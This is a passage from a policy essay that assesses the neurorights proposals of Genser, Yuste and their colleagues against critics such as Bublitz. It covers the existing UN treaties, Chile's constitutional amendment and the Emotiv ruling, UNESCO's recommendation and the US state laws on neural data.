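Yuste's wording for Coda Story requires people's behaviour to be free of all external influences, which no law could achieve, since a friend's advice is an external influence. The 2020 definition is better because it covers only "unknown manipulation" by neurotechnology. But it also promises people "ultimate control" over their decisions, and Bublitz objects that philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has that. The word "unknown" is also a problem, because a prisoner who knows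 that a device is changing his decisions needs protection at least as much as one who doesn't.

Bublitz would rather have lawyers work on a right against manipulation, which would need a theory of how manipulation differs from acceptable influence. The 2022 report quotes a UN expert on freedom of opinion who describes a right to form an opinion "by way of reasoning", which could help with such a theory. People can think about and reject the claim in an advertisement, even a dishonest one, but they have no claim to assess if someone stimulates their neurons to make them want the product.

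This distinction doesn't settle every case. Suppose a headband detects when its wearer is tired and prompts a shop to send an offer then. The offer is ordinary persuasion, but the timing exploits a weakness that the shop could detect only from the wearer's neural data. Genser and colleagues would go further than most advertising law. They want the general comment on Article 19 to address technology that unintentionally coerces people, which they compare to neuromarketing, the use of brain data to design advertising. But if coercion requires neither intention nor force, it is hard to see which advertisements wouldn't count as coercive.

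A narrower rule would forbid stimulating a person's nervous system to change their decisions unless they had agreed to that purpose. Courts could apply this rule without deciding whether free will exists. The headband case would then be a matter for privacy law, because the shop's misconduct lies in how it used the data.

### Fair access to mental augmentation

The report bases the right to fair access mainly on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), the ICCPR's companion treaty. Article 12 recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health, and Article 15 recognises the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

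Genser and colleagues argue that Article 12 would require equal access to implants that treat ALS if these implants became common enough in medicine to represent the highest attainable standard of health. They think the right is unlikely ever to cover a BCI that makes someone better at video games.

This is sensible, but it undermines the right they are defending. The implant for ALS restores an ability lost to illness, whereas mental augmentation raises abilities, usually in people who are well. Article 12 therefore supports access to treatment but does little to support access to augmentation. Article 15 is more promising because it isn't limited to health, though the report says it needs further interpretation first.

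Even the claim to treatment is weak. Article 2 of the ICESCR requires states to realise these rights "progressively" and to the maximum of their available resources. A patient in a poor country who can't get an implant probably has no claim as long as the government is taking reasonable steps with the money it has. The United States, where many neurotechnology companies are based, signed the ICESCR in 1977 but has never ratified it. The ban on discrimination is stronger because it applies immediately, so a state that paid for men's implants but not women's would be in breach.

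Bublitz asks whether the right to fair access promises access or only equality of access. A government that banned memory implants for everyone would satisfy a right to equality, while one that subsidised them for half the population might improve access but fail on equality. He also doubts that countries will agree on a single standard, since people reasonably disagree about whether enhancement is desirable. He would rather let countries experiment.

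Making augmentation affordable for everyone could still leave some people worse off. If an employer starts to favour applicants with memory implants, a subsidy would help an applicant who wants one and can't pay for it. But it would make things worse for an applicant who doesn't want brain surgery, because more of her competitors would have the implant. A right to augmentation therefore needs a right to refuse it, which the five neurorights don't explicitly include.

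Recent writing on enhancement treats inequality and autonomy together. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) discuss both in connection with implants for healthy people, and conclude that such implants raise questions about who we ought to be as well as practical ones. The Neurorights Foundation's March 2025 symposium on augmentation covered fair access. But unequal access to enhancement is still mostly a future problem, and a right that depends on public budgets will be hard to enforce when the problem arrives.

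### Algorithmic bias in hiring and policing

The 2022 report suggests how the hiring algorithm in *Horizons* could misread an applicant's brain data. EEG electrodes need good contact with the scalp, which is harder to achieve with some types of hair, and researchers who don't allow for this may leave people of colour out of their datasets. An algorithm trained on the remaining recordings learns to recognise concentration from other people's brain activity. A poor signal or an unfamiliar pattern from the applicant's headset could then make her look distracted.

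The same error in a police station could put someone in jail. Genser and colleagues warn that the brain activity of one group might "trend" towards guilty. As an invented example, suppose police test 1,000 innocent people from each of two groups for signs that they recognise a murder weapon. If the test wrongly flags 2% of one group and 8% of the other, it produces 20 false suspects in the first group and 80 in the second, even though its overall accuracy could still be high.

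Meta's 2026 typing decoder was much more accurate for its best participant than on average, so individual differences are large. But the study had only nine volunteers, far too few to show whether race, sex or disability contributed to those differences. To find out, developers would need to test many more people and publish the error rates for each group.

Existing law already covers much algorithmic bias. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (CERD) requires states to change laws that create or perpetuate racial discrimination, even unintentionally. The report ranks protection from algorithmic bias second only to agency. Many countries' employment laws would let a rejected applicant sue if she could show that a hiring test, whether a brain scan or a written exam, disadvantaged people of her race without good reason.

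Her harder problem is proof, because she probably doesn't know why she lost the job and only the company can compare error rates across groups. Genser and colleagues usefully point out that CERD has no provisions on building technology to be non-discriminatory from the start. A duty to test a decoder on different groups before selling it would help people who could never win a lawsuit.

The definition in *Horizons* doesn't clearly impose that duty. It protects people from technologies that "insert prejudices", but the algorithm in the EEG example fails because data is missing, not because anyone inserted a prejudice. The 2020 definition, which calls for countermeasures, is more practical. Neither definition would necessarily help an applicant whose brain is unusual. If the algorithm misreads her for reasons unrelated to any group, the test is inaccurate but not biased. She needs a right to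 an explanation and to a second assessment by a human.

Bublitz asks why the right should cover only algorithms, when human interviewers are biased too. An employer might reasonably replace a prejudiced interviewer with a less prejudiced algorithm, and a ban on all algorithmic bias could prevent that. He thinks the subject belongs in general AI regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when he wrote in 2022. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and it bans most AI systems that infer workers' emotions. The EU didn't need a neuroright to write that ban, which is much closer to something a worker in a brain-scanning helmet could use than a general right to be free from bias.

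## New rights, existing treaties or data law: how the case has changed

A narrow ban like the EU's is far from what Genser and his co-authors first asked for. In *Horizons* in 2021, Yuste, Genser and their colleagues argued for new human rights to protect mental privacy and agency. They proposed that the UN either write a treaty on neurorights or add a protocol to an existing treaty. General comments were only one of the seven measures they suggested.

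A year later, in their 2022 report, Genser and the same two co-authors reversed the order. They wanted treaty bodies to write or amend general comments. The General Assembly might also adopt a declaration, and companies could follow a code of conduct, though neither would be binding. The UN would consider a new treaty only if these measures left serious gaps over time.

They say this approach is efficient because the UN already has committees to interpret its treaties. Another reason may be that the UN human rights office, in a March 2022 paper they quote in a footnote, said the first question was whether existing law already provided "a sufficient basis". A new treaty would also have been slow. The ICCPR came 18 years after the Universal Declaration and took another ten years to enter into force.

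### How the 2022 report sorted the treaties

Genser and colleagues examined seven UN treaties: the ICCPR, the ICESCR, and the conventions on torture, disability, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and children's rights. They compared the articles with the five neurorights, looked for kinds of misuse that the five leave out, and sorted the articles by how much protection they offer. For the ICCPR, the result was:

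| Protection against misuse of neurotechnology | ICCPR articles |
|---|---|
| Already protects against most of it | 1 (self-determination) and 2 (non-discrimination), read together |
| Could protect with further interpretation | 7 (torture and experiments), 8 (forced labour), 9 (liberty and security), 14 (fair trial), 17 (privacy), 18 (thought), 19 (opinion) |
| Does not protect | 6 (life) |

Genser and colleagues give Articles 1 and 2 of the ICCPR more prominence than they deserve. Article 1 gives rights to peoples, not individuals, and Article 2 only requires states to apply the covenant's other rights without discrimination. They write that the two articles implicitly cover all five neurorights, but a page earlier they write that the ICCPR does not "meaningfully address" fair access or algorithmic bias. They don't discuss Article 26, which guarantees everyone equal protection of the law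 and is the obvious place to look for protection from bias.

Article 6 is also oddly placed, because it forbids arbitrary killing by any means. The example given is a headset that lets soldiers control weapons, where biases in a soldier's brain activity might get the wrong people killed.

The report is most useful on the articles that need interpretation. Article 8, for instance, lets courts sentence people to hard labour. Genser and colleagues want a general comment to specify that states may not make prisoners do that labour under the influence of a device that alters their agency or identity.

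They give no scoring method for their ranking of the five rights, which seems to reflect their own judgment. They ranked agency first, although they found some protection for it in only four treaties and some protection from bias in five, so they weren't simply counting treaties.

They noticed that broad provisions adapt to neurotechnology more easily than detailed ones, and that recent general comments are more likely to mention new technology. In 2021 the Committee on the Rights of the Child told states in a general comment to prohibit neuromarketing aimed at children, without any change to the treaty.

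### Do general comments bind states?

Genser and colleagues state in a footnote that general comments "are binding on all state parties". Most international lawyers would disagree. The ICCPR binds the states that ratified it, and it allows the Human Rights Committee to issue general comments but gives it no power to make law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that it should give the Committee's interpretations "great weight" but was not obliged to follow them. The United States and Britain formally objected to one general comment in 1995.

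The mistake matters because the 2022 strategy depends heavily on general comments. These are not binding, so the Committee cannot close Article 17's gap for stored brain recordings simply by adding a paragraph to one. A government can reject a comment it finds implausible, and the more a comment adds to the treaty, the easier it is to reject. A comment stating that "security of person" protects people from having their decisions taken over would be a modest step, but one declaring mental privacy absolute would be much easier to dismiss, since Article 17 forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference.

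The Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page on the United Nations reports briefings to the committees on torture and racial discrimination, but lists no general comment resulting from either.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't list the five neurorights. It also doesn't require a government agency to process brain data, although Genser and colleagues write that it does.

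Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, brought the main test in court. He had bought an EEG headset from Emotiv, an American company, which stored his recordings in its cloud and wouldn't let him export them without a paid licence. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that the company needed his specific consent to use the data for research, even in anonymised form. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

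The ruling was a victory for mental privacy, and Girardi did not have to show that anyone had decoded his thoughts. It shows that judges will enforce a right over brain data. But the court relied on both the new amendment and the constitution's older right to privacy, which has expressly covered personal data since 2018, so Girardi might have won the deletion without the amendment.

### Are new rights unnecessary, or even harmful?

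Bublitz, who rejected all five neurorights in 2022, has since argued that existing rights, properly interpreted, already protect people from the misuse of neurotechnology. An Indian court ruling gives this argument some support. Police in India have used a test in which a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court held that forcing anyone to take a polygraph or a related brain-wave test violates the constitution's existing protection against self-incrimination, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026).

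The Foundation has largely conceded this point, since it no longer advocates new human rights. It still disagrees with Bublitz about how much remains to be done. A right that lawyers can find by careful interpretation is of little use to someone whose local judge interprets it differently. A general comment would spare each victim from arguing the point again, and if Bublitz is right about the law, it should be uncontroversial. The stored recording is a harder case for him, because the disclosure may be lawful under Article 17 as the Committee now interprets it.

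Researchers at the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for human rights and humanitarian law, object on political grounds that a campaign for new rights may fail and weaken existing ones. If a lawyer used the ICCPR to challenge a government for scanning detainees' brains, the government could quote neurorights advocates, who wrote that existing treaties are "ill-equipped" to protect people. If states had also debated and rejected a neurorights treaty, the government could add that they had chosen not to restrict brain scanning.

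The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is a precedent on the other side. The UN adopted it in 2006 to apply existing rights to people whom states had neglected, and it doesn't seem to have weakened the older treaties. Its supporters could argue that disabled people already had these rights and needed them spelled out. Genser's side can make the same argument about neurotechnology more easily now that it has dropped its demand for new rights. But the phrase "protection gap" still carries some of the risk, because anyone who uses it concedes that existing law might not apply.

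### What the UN and UNESCO recommend

UN bodies have mostly worked on safeguards. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 51/3, which recognised both neurotechnology's promise for health and the ethical and legal questions it raises. The Foundation says it supported the draft and helped with the study that followed, *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), by the Council's Advisory Committee.

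Secretary-General António Guterres went further in a report on criminal justice dated August 2026, which a UN official presented to the General Assembly that October. He recommended that states prohibit all compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems, including lie detection and the decoding of thoughts. He also said that anyone who consents should have an independent lawyer, and that courts should scrutinise the consent because suspects and prisoners are under pressure.

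Guterres also wants courts to exclude neural data obtained by torture or in violation of freedom of thought. This would protect a suspect whose confession police decode painlessly during sleep, because the suspect would no longer have to prove pain. Guterres is stricter here than Genser and colleagues, who would have let courts and police collect brain data without consent in the "narrowest circumstances". His recommendations don't bind governments and, according to Inside BCI, have no timetable.

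The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a broader recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It recommends that governments keep the technology affordable, advises against non-medical use by children, and calls for explicit consent in workplaces and tighter rules on products that influence behaviour. It therefore covers fair access and agency as well as mental privacy.

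An early draft of UNESCO's recommendation respected "the desire of some people not to take part". This is close to a right to refuse augmentation, which the five neurorights do not include. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO, quoted in UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), compares users of neurotechnology to restaurant customers, who can complain about a meal that made them ill without knowing how to cook. But the recommendation is not binding, so a user with a complaint still needs a national law.

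### Why Genser turned to neural data

The Foundation has had more success with binding law in American states, where it has pursued a much smaller goal. Genser told Coda Story that consumer privacy laws protect biometric, genetic and biological information but do not cover neural data, which is "electrical and not biological". He told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that none of the 15 state privacy laws at the time directly addressed neural data.

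The distinction between electrical and biological is mistaken, since living cells produce the brain's electricity. Colorado's privacy act also gave neural data some protection before it was amended. The act already covered any personal data linked to an identifiable customer, and it required consent to process data revealing a mental or physical health condition. A company that used a headband to detect depression would therefore have needed consent.

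Genser's point about raw recordings was stronger. If a company stored a customer's EEG without inferring anything about her health, the recording probably received only the ordinary protection for personal data, which let the company process it unless she objected. Classifying neural data as "sensitive" would require the company to get her consent first.

### What the Colorado law covers

The Foundation helped to draft Colorado's amendment, and Genser stood behind the governor when he signed it in April 2024. It was the first American law aimed at consumers' neural data. Yet the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) has a drafting problem, which comes from how three definitions fit together:

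1. "Sensitive data" includes "biological data".
2. "Biological data" means data from a person's body, including its "neural properties", that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes".
3. "Biological data" includes "neural data", meaning information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process.

The law Genser helped write puts neural data in the category he says it doesn't belong to. More seriously, the identification condition may apply to neural data too. Victory (2025) reads the law this way in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* and points out that companies don't currently use neural data to identify people. If Victory is right, the amendment wouldn't apply to a meditation company that recorded its customers' EEG to track their moods.

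The law firm Hunton notes that the definition of neural data contains no such condition. On this reading, the sentence "'Biological data' includes neural data" covers all neural data, whatever its use. The legislature's opening declaration supports this reading, because it lists biological data and neural data as separate additions to "sensitive data" and states that neural data "always contains sensitive information" that may link it to a person. A court that looked at the law's purpose would probably prefer the broader reading, but a company could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

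### Later laws and the rights they serve

Four more states have passed laws, each with a different weakness. The table draws on Victory's comparison, the Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* page on the United States, and accounts of Vermont's law in Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) and FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

| State | In force | Main limit | Foundation's part |
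|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | May cover only data used for identification | Co-drafted the bill |
| California | January 2025 | Extra protection applies only when a company uses the data to infer something about a customer | Advised the sponsor and testified |
| Montana | October 2025 | May apply only to companies that handle genetic data | Says it advised the sponsor |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Covers only the central nervous system | None |
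| Vermont | January 2028 | Only the attorney general can enforce it | Gave lawmakers a briefing note on a separate neurorights bill |

The Neurorights Foundation's account of Montana's bill is inconsistent. According to its website, it first met the sponsor in February 2025, and he introduced the bill after long consultations. The briefing note it gave Vermont, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), dates the bill's introduction to 15 January. One of the dates may be wrong. Delaware's legislature has also passed a neural-data bill, but the governor had not signed it when Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws.

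At the federal level, three senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025 with advice from the Foundation. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to study neural data, but wouldn't itself give consumers new rights. It appears not to have passed. Antonopoulos wrote in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that federal protection still rested on the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices.

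Canada's privacy commissioner added neural data collected by businesses to official guidance on sensitive information in February 2026. The guidance interprets an existing law, much as the 2022 report recommends that treaty bodies interpret existing treaties. The Neurorights Foundation does not claim a role in the change. Chile's constitution had already protected neural data for more than four years, although the Foundation calls Canada the first country to protect it as sensitive at the national level.

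Nearly all of these measures serve mental privacy alone. Sean Pauzauskie, the Foundation's medical director, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate any AI that uses it. The laws therefore don't address most algorithmic bias. Colorado's privacy act doesn't cover job applicants, so it wouldn't protect the rejected applicant in *Horizons*. Montana's law defines "mental augmentation" but doesn't give anyone access to it.

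Vermont comes closest to protecting agency and identity. A second law there, which the governor signed in May 2026, sets out neurological rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised neurotechnological interventions, according to DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*.

### The same inference from other data

If one company infers that a customer is depressed from her EEG headband, and another infers it from her voice and slow typing, California's neural-data rule covers only the first company, though the harm to her is the same. For this reason, the privacy scholar Solove argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protecting neural data is not enough. Victory makes a similar point about heart rate, breathing and sweat, which can reveal emotions as well as a brain recording can.

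A law that defined neural data broadly enough to cover every trace of nervous activity could make ordinary keyboard data "sensitive", because typing depends on signals from the brain to the fingers. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) proposes regulating how the data is used instead, partly so that privacy rules don't obstruct basic research.

In its briefing note, the Neurorights Foundation advises states to leave inferences from other biosensors out of neural-data laws. It says that all four states with such laws at the time had considered and rejected the broader approach, because data from other biosensors is much less sensitive and each type has its own industry ready to fight regulation. The political argument is strong, since Colorado's senate passed its neural-data bill 34–0 and a bill that also covered every smartwatch would have had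 far more opponents. The claim about sensitivity is weaker, because consumer EEG currently reveals so little that a company could usually learn much more about someone's thoughts from her messages or search history.

Regulating use also has a weakness, because a recording may be transferred several times before anyone finds a use for it. States could now limit the storage and sale of neural recordings and forbid particular inferences from any source, such as an employer's guess about a worker's mental health. Johnson (2026) reported in August, in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, that companies, unions and lawmakers in California are already disputing what employers may do with brain data.
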